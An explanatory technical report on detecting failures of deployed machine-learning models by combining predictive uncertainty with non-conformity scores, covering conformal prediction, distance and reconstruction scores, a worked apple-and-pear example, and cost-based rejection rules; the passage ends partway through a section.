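# Combining predictive uncertainty and non-conformity scores to detect model failure

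## What counts as failure, uncertainty and non-conformity

Failure detection means judging which outputs of a trained machine-learning model are wrong while the model is in use. The correct answers are not known at that point, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signals. One is predictive uncertainty, a number computed from the model that expresses how uncertain its output is for a given input. Another is a non-conformity score, which measures how poorly an example fits a set of reference data. In this report, a higher value of either means a more suspicious input, though many papers use the opposite sign.

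A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other if the airplane happens to have the features that separate the two classes, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The answer is then wrong even though the uncertainty is low. A classifier can also be right about an unfamiliar input. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. At the strongest setting, their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 37.9%, but it still labelled one of the brightened cats correctly.

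A monitor based only on uncertainty accepts the airplane, and one based only on non-conformity rejects the cat. Combining the two signals might predict failure better than using one, but these examples don't show whether it does or why it should. If the network was also confident about the brightened cat, both images have low uncertainty and high non-conformity, so a rule that uses only those scores can't distinguish them. The combined scores might still give a better estimate of how often predictions with such scores are wrong.

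*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), an early paper in the modern literature, treated detecting misclassified inputs and detecting inputs from a different distribution as related problems and tried one score on both. The score was softmax confidence, the largest class probability a classifier outputs, and it tended to be higher for correctly classified examples than for misclassified or out-of-distribution ones. Research then split, and by 2022 four separate fields shared the stated aim of catching a classifier's failures, each with its own metrics and baselines (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*).

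### Failure

In classification, a failure is a wrong prediction. The failure label is 1 when the predicted class $\hat y$ differs from the true class $y$, and 0 otherwise. If the true class is not one the model can predict, as with the airplane, any prediction is a failure.

Regression models predict a quantity, and almost every prediction has some error, so a prediction counts as a failure only when its error exceeds a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$, that is, when $|y - \hat y| > \varepsilon$. Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2024) stress in *PAGER* that the right tolerance depends on the use. An error of two degrees may be harmless in a weather app but disastrous in a chemical reactor. Changing $\varepsilon$ changes which predictions count as failures and can change which detector looks best.

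A multi-step task, such as a robot arm putting a cup on a shelf, counts as a failure if it is unfinished when time runs out. Each attempt has one failure label, but the scores are computed at every step, and a single odd movement may do no harm if the robot recovers.

None of these definitions refers to the training data. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate different kinds of OOD input with a classifier for apes and bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training set is a shifted input with a valid label, and the classifier may well classify it correctly. A meerkat has no valid label but belongs to the same general subject, so it is near-OOD. A picture of a house number is far-OOD.

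An OOD input and a wrong prediction are therefore different things. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. Retraining the model changes its scope but not the set of OOD inputs. The brightened cat is OOD but inside the scope, while an ordinary test image that the network mislabels is in-distribution but outside it. The boundary of "OOD" is also vague, unlike that of "wrong". At a milder brightness setting, the network still labelled 80.4% of the images correctly, and it is hard to say whether those images had left the training distribution.

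To see how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD input and accepts everything else. This was possible because they had built the test sets and knew which images were OOD. They tested two network architectures on three image datasets, each paired with nine OOD sets, and measured the share of the network's errors that the detector caught. For novel classes, the case that suits such a detector best, the median share was below 93%. It was lower still for altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and for adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. On both, the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

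The exact percentage depends on the mix of inputs. If a network errs on 6.3% of ordinary inputs, as the paper's network did on CIFAR-10, and on every novel one, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors when half of all inputs are novel. When one in ten is novel, it catches 64%, because more of the errors come from ordinary inputs, which such a detector never flags. OOD detection alone would miss a large part of the errors in a deployment where novel inputs are rare.

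### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty, one of the two sources of predictive uncertainty, comes from lack of knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) give the example of a training set with one cat and a hundred dogs. A model trained on this set performs acceptably on dogs but fails on many cats, and more cat photographs would help.

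Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data would not remove it. For example, repeated ruler measurements of a table differ because the markings never line up with the edge in quite the same way. Averaging many readings may reduce the error, given assumptions about how the errors behave, but the next single reading will be as noisy as the last.

Both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can lead to failure. Aleatoric uncertainty can do so even on familiar inputs. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 resembles many training examples, but the model may still pick the wrong digit. Epistemic uncertainty is closer to non-conformity because it should be high where training data are sparse. If estimates of it were perfect, a separate measure of unfamiliarity might add little.

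Uncertainty estimates are far from perfect indicators of failure. Thiagarajan and colleagues tested a model on a function that equals $x^2$ except between 2.25 and 3.01, where it drops by 20. The training data had a gap there, so the model had no evidence of the drop. For inputs between 2.2 and 2.7, the estimated uncertainty stayed low although the predictions were far from the true curve. Uncertainty can also be high where predictions are accurate, because a model can extrapolate well to inputs outside its training range.

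### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns non-conformity scores into prediction sets, or into statistical tests, with a guaranteed average error rate. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a calibration set of examples that were not used in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) describe the procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. As a toy example, suppose a classifier chooses between cat, dog and fox, the calibration set has nine labelled photographs, and the user will accept an error rate of $\alpha = 0.2$.

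1. Score each calibration photograph by $s(x,y) = 1 - \hat p(y \mid x)$, one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. Say the nine scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90.
2. Find the threshold $\hat q$, which is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ in that list. Here $n = 9$, so the position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$ and $\hat q = 0.70$.
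3. For a new photograph, put into the prediction set every class whose score is at most 0.70, that is, every class with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the model gives a new photograph the probabilities 0.50 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.15 for fox, the prediction set is {cat, dog}. With 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 it is {cat}. The theorem is that

$$P\big(Y_{\text{test}} \in C(X_{\text{test}})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

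so in the toy case the set contains the true class at least 80% of the time.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration and test examples could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new photograph's score, computed with its true class, is equally likely to take any of the ten places among the ten scores (ignoring ties). It therefore has an 8/10 probability of falling at or below the eighth calibration score, in which case the set contains the true class. The proof doesn't depend on the model's quality, so the guarantee holds even with a useless score, but the sets become large and uninformative.

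The coverage guarantee is an average over both inputs and possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B, and prediction sets that are always right for A and never for B. Overall coverage is 90%, which meets a 90% target, but the guarantee is worthless to anyone in group B. Guaranteeing coverage for each individual input is impossible without further assumptions. Once the calibration set is fixed, long-run coverage may also be above or below the target. With nine calibration points and a target of 80%, the standard deviation of this coverage across calibration sets is about 12 percentage points. With 1,000 points and a target of 90%, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

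The airplane violates the assumption because it did not come from the distribution that supplied the calibration photographs. If the classifier assigns it a 97% probability of being a cat, the prediction set is {cat}, which shows no uncertainty. Weighting the calibration scores can partly correct for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a scan reader whose calibration set is half infants, deployed where infants are 5% of patients. Giving more weight to the adults' scores restores the guarantee if we know how much the frequency of each kind of input has changed. Weighting does not help with inputs like the airplane, which are of a kind that the calibration set could never have contained.

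### Three meanings of non-conformity

The literature uses "non-conformity" for at least three different quantities, and a claim about one often fails for another.

In its original meaning, non-conformity is the score $s(x,y)$ of an input together with a candidate label, as in the toy case. At test time a monitor can compute this score for every candidate, but it cannot identify the true label's score because the true label is unknown. In regression the usual score is $|y - \hat y|$, which for the true $y$ is the error itself. Once the labels arrive, it is too late to flag the original predictions, but the scores can still be used for auditing. *The Lifecycle of a Statistical Model* (Ali, Cauchois and Duchi, 2021) compares new scores with calibration scores to find regions of the input space where a deployed model has got worse.

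Scoring the model's predicted label instead gives one minus the softmax confidence in the toy case. This is already a measure of predictive uncertainty, so combining it with uncertainty would use the same signal twice. With $|y - \hat y|$, the score is always zero. The label-based score does have the coverage guarantee above, but that guarantee applies to the prediction set. It doesn't bound the probability that the single predicted label is wrong, given the monitor's inputs.

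A score computed from the input alone, $s(x)$, needs no label. A typical example is the distance between the new input and the training inputs, measured on the network's internal features. Such a score can have its own conformal guarantee. Let $\hat q$ be the same quantile, taken over the scores of $n$ clean calibration inputs, and suppose the detector raises an alarm when $s(x) > \hat q$. If a new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, the probability of an alarm is at most $\alpha$. The conformal p-value, which is the corrected share of calibration scores at least as extreme as the new one, gives an equivalent test. The guarantee bounds false alarms on clean inputs, where "false" means that the input was in-distribution, regardless of what the model predicted for it. It does not bound how many OOD inputs the detector misses, and it would hold even if the score were random noise.

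Manifold non-conformity, the score in PAGER, measures how poorly a test input fits the training inputs and targets taken together. Because the test input has no label, PAGER uses it as a reference point from which the model must predict the known targets of training examples, and takes the largest error as the score. Thiagarajan and colleagues propose this score because exchangeability fails on shifted data, which makes conformal intervals unreliable where failure detection is most needed. This objection holds against the coverage guarantee but is weaker against an alarm based on the input alone, since the guarantee only covers inputs exchangeable with the calibration set and the alarm is meant to flag shifted ones. PAGER has no calibration step and no bound on its error rate, so it has to be justified empirically.

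### Measuring a failure detector

Two measures recur throughout the experiments. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The risk-coverage curve belongs to selective prediction, in which the model may decline to answer when a score passes a threshold. It plots the error rate among accepted predictions against the share accepted. Five invented predictions, accepted in order from the least suspicious, show both:

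| Score | Prediction | Share accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | correct | 20% | 0% |
| 0.3 | correct | 40% | 0% |
| 0.4 | wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 0.5 | correct | 80% | 25% |
| 0.9 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

A wrong prediction can be paired with a correct one in six ways, and the wrong one has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, is roughly the average of the last column, 0.20.

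An uncertainty score with a high AUROC can still be wrong on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. Entropy, an uncertainty score that is high when the class probabilities are nearly equal, separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.97, but some of the clothing still received very low entropy. This AUROC measures OOD detection rather than failure detection, and papers do not always make that difference obvious.

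AUROC does not depend on how many failures there are. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method that alters the classifier can therefore get a higher AUROC by making the classifier less accurate, if the added failures are easy to detect. They prefer the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, because extra errors raise it.

On test sets that mix familiar and OOD inputs, someone has to decide what an accepted OOD input costs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, count each one as an error:

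$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{accepted misclassified in-distribution inputs} + \text{accepted OOD inputs}}{\text{all accepted inputs}}.$$

They also compute coverage over in-distribution inputs only, so rejecting out-of-distribution inputs doesn't reduce a monitor's coverage. Both choices are right for novel classes, because the model has no correct label to give. But the same formula would count a correctly labelled cat as an error if it were applied to brightened photographs.

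## Choosing the two scores: what each detects and what it misses

Anyone building a monitor has several uncertainty scores and several non-conformity scores to choose from. They differ in cost and in the failures they overlook. An invented problem makes them easier to compare. Suppose a classifier sorts green apples from green pears by shape, $x_1$, and colour, $x_2$. On the shape scale, apples average −1 and pears average +1. On the colour scale, both average 0, yellower fruit scores higher and redder fruit lower. Within each class, the two measurements are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If apples and pears are equally common, the best classifier is

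$$p(\text{pear} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x_1}}.$$

Colour is missing from the formula because it has the same distribution in both classes.

The classifier then receives five items. An ordinary pear has shape and colour values of (1.5, 0.5), and an unusually long apple is at (0.1, 0.2). The other three are unlike the training data: a lemon at (2, 5), a dark red apple at (−2, −4) and a cucumber at (10, 0). The classifier labels the dark red apple correctly and calls the other four items pears. A failure in this example is a wrong label, so the classifier fails on the long apple, the lemon and the cucumber. The lemon and the cucumber would be failures under either label, because neither is an apple or a pear.

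### Softmax confidence and entropy

The cheapest uncertainty scores use only the class probabilities $p_k(x)$ that the classifier already outputs. One is $1 - \max_k p_k(x)$, which turns softmax confidence into a score that rises with suspicion. Another is predictive entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x).$$

If the probabilities were correct, $1 - \max_k p_k(x)$ would be the chance that the predicted label is wrong. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.04, although the top class is equally likely to be wrong in both cases. In practice, the two scores can detect errors about equally well. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and both scores detected its errors on ordinary test images with an AUROC of 0.923.

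Both scores can be low on a wrong prediction because softmax only compares the known classes with one another. It converts logits $z_k$ (raw class scores) into probabilities by $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12 and 5 give the top class a probability of 0.999, and so do logits of −5 and −12. An input that fits no class well can therefore get high confidence if it fits one class better than the rest. The model is built as if no other classes existed, which Valdenegro-Toro calls the closed-set assumption.

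Confidence can also grow with distance from the training data. In the fruit problem, it rises as an input moves away from the boundary at $x_1 = 0$, even where there were no training fruit. The model assigns the cucumber a probability of being a pear that is within a few billionths of 1. It assigns the lemon 98.2%, the same as a green pear of that shape, because colour has no effect on the prediction.

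Real networks have a similar blind spot. A typical image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and then computes the logits from them. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that, near any given input, softmax confidence responds to small feature changes along only one direction. In ViT-B/16, a widely used image network with 768 features, small changes along the other 767 directions leave confidence almost unaffected. The responsive direction varies from input to input. A complementary score would have to use the other directions, but the argument does not show that they contain anything useful about failure.

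Li and colleagues measured these blind spots in 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images, scores computed from the logits, including softmax confidence and entropy, also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average. These scores did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures.

The same scores were high on some familiar images, particularly photographs showing objects from several classes, and separated these images from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This weakness is serious for an OOD detector but less so for a failure detector, because a model that must name one of several objects may well give an answer that counts as wrong.

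### Disagreement between predictions

A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting weights and averages the predictions. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and repeats each prediction with different randomly chosen units switched off. Either way, the monitor has $K$ predictions for one input and can measure how much they differ. In regression, where $f_k$ is the $k$-th prediction and $\bar f$ their mean, the usual score is the variance,

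$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f_k(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2.$$

In classification, the entropy of the averaged probabilities $\bar p$ splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\big(p^{(k)}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The mutual information $I$ is the part of the total entropy due to disagreement between ensemble members. Suppose two members each give a picture a 50% chance of being a cat and 50% of being a dog. The total entropy is 0.69 and $I$ is zero. If one member is certain of cat and the other of dog, the average prediction and total entropy are unchanged, but $I$ is now 0.69 because all of the entropy comes from disagreement. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses mutual information as the score for dropout and, for ensembles, sums the variance of each class probability across members.

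Total uncertainty is the more natural score for failure detection, because the averaged prediction has no better than even odds of being correct in either case. Disagreement is more useful for deciding whether to collect more data.

These scores take more computation than softmax confidence. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) compared them on networks that replace slow engineering simulations. The ensemble needed five trained networks and five evaluations per case, while dropout needed one trained network and 20 evaluations. With so few predictions, the estimated spread is noisy. Under idealised assumptions, the relative standard error of the standard deviation estimated from $K$ predictions is about $1/\sqrt{2(K-1)}$, which is 35% for five predictions and 16% for 20.

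Neither method compares the input with the training data. Disagreement is high on an unfamiliar input only if the predictions happen to differ there, and they often don't. In the fruit problem, members trained on finite samples would each pick up a slight accidental dependence on colour. Say this replaces $2x_1$ in the exponent with $2x_1 + \epsilon x_2$, where $\epsilon$ ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 across members. The lemon's probability of being a pear then ranges from 97.1% to 98.9%, so every member is confidently wrong.

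More training data would make this worse, since the accidental dependence on colour would shrink and the members would agree even more closely about the lemon. Li and colleagues observed the same effect in a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks whose final layer had a probability distribution over its weights. As the training set grew, this distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network with fixed weights. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to fall as data accumulate, but the added data contained no examples from outside the three classes.

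Tangsali and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks to predict air pressure on fastback cars and tested it on estate cars and notchbacks. On estates, the ensemble's pressure error was 35% higher than on fastbacks, but its predicted standard deviation was only 11% higher. The standard deviation still distinguished estates from fastbacks with an AUROC of 0.88. On notchbacks, which are closer in shape to fastbacks, the AUROC was 0.56, within the margin of error of chance (0.5). But the pressure error on notchbacks was only about 4% higher than on fastbacks, so missing this shift matters much less for failure detection than the AUROC suggests.

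Making an ensemble use less memory can remove nearly all the disagreement between its members. In BatchEnsemble, all members share most of their weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested a small four-member version trained on handwritten digits. The members almost never disagreed, even on OOD inputs, and their weights were nearly identical. Fully separate networks of the same design disagreed substantially.

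### Predicting the error directly

Even a diverse ensemble can miss an error that all its members share. In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) give an example with a Gaussian process, a regression method that outputs a standard deviation with each prediction. They fitted it to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2, and in the gap the true curve ran well outside the predicted band. The band shows how much the functions allowed by the model's assumptions can vary, so it can be too narrow if those assumptions are wrong. PAGER's example of a function with a hidden drop has the same problem.

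DEUP, short for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, avoids relying on spread alone by learning from observed errors:

1. Train the main model $f$.
2. Compute its loss on held-out labelled examples. The training examples won't do, because the model's errors on them are misleadingly small.
3. Train a second model, $e(x)$, to predict that loss from the input.
4. Subtract an estimate $a(x)$ of the aleatoric uncertainty, which leaves $u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$ as the epistemic uncertainty.

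$e(x)$ estimates the conditional risk, which is the model's expected loss at a given input. For squared error, this equals the noise variance plus the squared gap between the prediction and the true average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the prediction is 3 away from the true average, the conditional risk is $4 + 9 = 13$, and the squared gap, 9, is the epistemic part. Lahlou and colleagues use the epistemic part to decide where to gather data. A failure monitor should normally use $e(x)$ itself, because noise also pushes errors past the tolerance.

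An error predictor requires running only one small extra model, but it needs labelled examples that the main model has not used. It can also be wrong on the same inputs as the main model. If the held-out fruit are all green apples and pears, the second model learns that errors cluster near $x_1 = 0$. Nothing in its training data links lemons to errors, so it would probably give the lemon a low score. Lahlou and colleagues allow the held-out set to include OOD examples, which helps if the designer can obtain examples like those the system will receive.

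### Distance and reconstruction error

Most input-based non-conformity scores work in the network's feature space, where $h(x)$ is the list of features just before the final layer. The Mahalanobis distance summarises each class $c$ by its average feature vector $\mu_c$ and uses a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary within a class:

$$d_M(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

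The matrix rescales each direction by its normal variation, so a deviation of three units counts as 3 if the standard deviation in that direction is one unit, and as 1 if it is three units. The measurements in the fruit problem already have a standard deviation of 1, so $d_M$ is the ordinary distance to the nearer class average. This distance is 5.1 for the lemon and 0.92 for the long apple.

This score needs little storage and is quick to compute, but it assumes that every class forms an elliptical cloud of the same shape. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) notes that deep features may not fit this assumption and that the score can then fail even on simple synthetic test images. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the length of the feature vectors, which varies strongly across and within classes. The Mahalanobis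 distance had a false-positive rate of 31.3% with one ImageNet network and 58.2% with a similar one. The paper proposes normalising the features before computing the distance.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids any assumption about shape. It is the distance from $h(x)$ to its $k$-th closest training example,

$$d_k(x) = \lVert h(x) - h(x_{(k)}) \rVert.$$

The drawback is that the monitor has to store the training features and search them for every input. *Don't Collapse Your Features* uses the angle between feature vectors instead of the straight-line distance.

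With either distance, the designer can compare the input with all the training data, the nearest class or the predicted class. Suppose an input's features lie among those of cats but the model labels it a dog. The input is close to the nearest class but far from the predicted class. Distance to the predicted class can therefore expose a suspicious label, because it depends on the prediction as well as the input.

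Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a shorter code and then tries to restore it. If $E$ is the compression and $D$ the restoration, the score is

$$r(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2.$$

An autoencoder trained only on normal data is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs by reconstructing them badly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a comparison of detectors for agents that learn by trial and error, lists the autoencoder's main limitation as reconstructing some OOD inputs too well. In the fruit problem, suppose a linear autoencoder can keep only one number per fruit. It keeps shape, which varies more than colour across the two classes, and gives every fruit the average colour of 0. The lemon's colour differs from that average by 5, so its reconstruction error is $5^2 = 25$. The cucumber has an extreme shape but an average colour, so its error is zero.

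### What input-based scores miss

The model fails on the long apple even though it lies in the middle of the training data. About two thirds of training pears are farther from the pear average than it is, so no reasonable distance threshold would flag it. Randomly mislabelled training examples cause a similar problem because they make predictions in a region unreliable without making the inputs there look unusual.

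All the test images in Gogulapati's experiment came from the training distribution. On these images, distance to the average of the predicted class ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for softmax confidence. Gogulapati deliberately chose a simple distance that ignores correlations between features, so a better one might narrow the gap.

Input-based scores also miss unfamiliar inputs if the network has discarded what makes them different. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The training task didn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and the two overlapped heavily in feature space. The Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537.

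To estimate how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples of both ImageNet and OOD features, an advantage no real monitor has. On ImageNet-OOD, a test set of images close to ImageNet's, the classifier's AUROC was still more than five points short of perfect, even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. They treat this shortfall as a limit on every feature-based method, but it only limits linear ones, since a curved boundary might still separate the features.

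A second problem is that the distance includes many directions irrelevant to the shift. When Li and colleagues kept only the best set of directions for each OOD dataset, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

False alarms come from unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly, like the brightened cat. The dark red apple is 4.1 from the apple average, mostly because of its colour, but it is still recognisable as an apple by its shape. A distance more sensitive to colour would flag the apple even more strongly.

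A score can do badly on an OOD benchmark by accepting inputs that the model classifies correctly. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used SNLI, a different dataset with the same task and labels, as OOD data. The model's uncertainty scores accepted over 95% of SNLI examples, which counts as a near-total failure of OOD detection, although many of the accepted predictions may have been right.

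### Four combinations of the scores

The table gives all the scores for the five items. Suppose a monitor raises an uncertainty alarm when the uncertainty score is above 0.3 and a distance alarm when the distance score is above 3, which is true of only about 1% of training fruit.

| Item | Prediction | $1 -$ softmax confidence | Distance $d_M$ | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pear | pear, right | 0.047 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
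| Long apple | pear, wrong | 0.450 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Lemon | pear, wrong | 0.018 | 5.10 | 25 |
| Dark red apple | apple, right | 0.018 | 4.12 | 16 |
| Cucumber | pear, wrong | 0.000 | 9.00 | 0 |

Uncertainty catches the long apple but misses the lemon and the cucumber. Distance catches the lemon and the cucumber but misses the long apple, and it raises a false alarm on the dark red apple. Stopping whenever either score raises an alarm catches all three failures, with that one false alarm. If the non-conformity score were reconstruction error instead of distance, the cucumber would pass both checks.

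In general, two scores with two thresholds divide inputs into four groups. "Certain" and "typical" here describe low scores, which may be misleading.

| | Typical input | Atypical input |
|---|---|---|
| Certain prediction | Example: a dog that a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks confidently calls a cat. Likely cause of failure: missing features, or consistently wrong training labels. Response: accept, but check a random sample by hand. | Example: the lemon, or an airplane given to a cat-and-dog classifier. Likely cause: an unknown class, or extrapolation beyond the data. Response: get a second opinion before acting on the prediction. |
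| Uncertain prediction | Example: a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. Likely cause: ambiguity or noise. Response: offer both answers, or take a better measurement. | Example: a strange animal with features of both cats and dogs. Likely cause: too little relevant training data. Response: decline to answer, then label the input and others like it for retraining. |

The model's predictions are correct for most inputs in the certain and typical group, so accepting them is sensible. The few failures there are the hardest to find because neither score flags them, so combining the scores doesn't help. Random checks are the only remedy in the table that could find them.

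The group of certain but atypical inputs contains both the lemon and the dark red apple. Whether a second opinion is worth getting depends on the share of failures in this group. A designer can learn that share only from labelled examples of atypical inputs.

### When the two scores overlap

A score called "uncertainty" and one called "non-conformity" may contain the same information. Tangsali and colleagues also tested a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. Its epistemic uncertainty depends on how far an input's features lie from a set of learned reference points, so it is effectively a distance score. Like other distance scores, it stays low when the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as familiar ones.

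The same experiments show that a change to a score can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs but better at ranking errors. In one set of airflow simulations, the test cases had wing angles outside the training range. The distance-based epistemic part detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.914. Adding a learned estimate of the model's remaining error lowered the AUROC to 0.849 but raised the rank correlation with actual error size from 0.638 to 0.682.

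Some systems use uncertainty as the non-conformity score. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras and joint sensors will register next. It then uses the average standard deviation of the network's predictions as the score and calibrates it by conformal prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) treats "OOD score" and "non-conformity score" as synonyms. Its examples include negative softmax confidence, nearest-neighbour distance and reconstruction error. DEUP also mixes the two kinds of score, since its error predictor can take an estimate of the training density and an ensemble's variance as inputs.

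The two scores should err on different inputs for a combination to be useful. A more precise test is to take inputs with about the same uncertainty and check whether the failures among them have higher non-conformity than the successes. A distance used as the non-conformity score can rank failures well on its own and still add nothing to the uncertainty score by this test.

On ImageNet, Shin and Kim compared each input with training examples of its predicted class instead of with all training examples. This raised the AUROC of their distance scores by 5.6 points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax confidence. They argue that distance to the predicted class largely measures how well the input separates from the other classes, which softmax confidence already reflects.

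The added information came from directions the classifier uses little. Shin and Kim removed the 512 directions in which the features vary most and measured nearest-neighbour distance in the remaining directions. In the fruit problem, this would mean ignoring shape and measuring only colour, so the lemon would still stand out but the cucumber would not.

Restricting the comparison to the predicted class also helped more under distribution shift than one would expect from the 0.2-point difference. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are difficult for classifiers, the class-specific distance still improved on softmax confidence for every network tested. The version that ignored class helped less, and with ViT-B/16 it made the ranking worse.

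Adding a distance can also lower performance on familiar data. Gogulapati's logistic regression on softmax confidence, entropy and distance had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.924 without distance. The experiment used one trained network and no shifted images, so it could not test whether distance would have caught failures like the lemon.

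## The best rule if both quantities were known

The fruit monitor raised an alarm whenever either score passed its own threshold. Nothing in the example justified those two thresholds, and the monitor accepted any item that stayed just below both. Theory supplies a better rule for a designer who knows two quantities exactly at every input $x$. One is the conditional risk $r(x)$, here the probability that the predicted label is wrong if $x$ comes from the training distribution. The other is the likelihood ratio

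$$g(x) = \frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)},$$

which says how much more probable $x$ is under the OOD distribution $p_O$ than under the training distribution $p_I$. In practice, one minus softmax confidence serves as an estimate of $r$, and a distance often stands in for $g$.

In this section, a failure is a wrong label. The rules of Narasimhan and Franc below also assume that every label given to an OOD input is wrong, as when a cat-and-dog classifier labels an airplane.

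### Comparing the costs at one input

A deployed classifier receives a mixture of familiar and OOD inputs. It should reject the OOD inputs and also the familiar ones that it is likely to mislabel. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, put a cost on each undesirable outcome. Rejecting a familiar input costs $c_{\text{in}}$, accepting an OOD input costs $c_{\text{out}}$, and accepting a familiar input with a wrong label costs $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$. The total to minimise is

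$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,P_I(\text{wrong, accepted}) + c_{\text{in}}\,P_I(\text{rejected}) + c_{\text{out}}\,P_O(\text{accepted}).$$

The decision at one input does not affect the cost at any other, so the best rule takes the cheaper action at each $x$ separately:

1. Rejecting $x$ contributes $c_{\text{in}}\,p_I(x)$.
2. Accepting $x$ contributes $(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,p_I(x)\,r(x) + c_{\text{out}}\,p_O(x)$.
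3. Dividing both by $p_I(x)$ shows that rejection is cheaper when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,r(x) + c_{\text{out}}\,g(x) > c_{\text{in}}.$$

If $p_I(x)=0$, rejection costs nothing and the rule always rejects.

Suppose the loss is 0.2 for rejecting a familiar input, 0.3 for accepting an OOD input and 0.5 for accepting a wrong label. The rule becomes $r + 0.6g > 0.4$. At $g = 0$, the system rejects an input only if its risk is above 40%. At $g = 0.5$, a risk above 10% is enough, and above $g = 0.67$ the system rejects the input however low its risk. Narasimhan and colleagues describe this as a confidence threshold that varies from input to input. Unlike the fruit monitor, the rule can add up two moderate values. An input with $r = 0.25$ and $g = 0.3$ scores 0.43, so the rule rejects it, although neither value would be enough alone.

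Each single-score rule is a special case. If accepting OOD inputs costs nothing, then $c_{\text{out}} = 0$ and the rule rejects when

$$r(x) > \frac{c_{\text{in}}}{1-c_{\text{in}}}.$$

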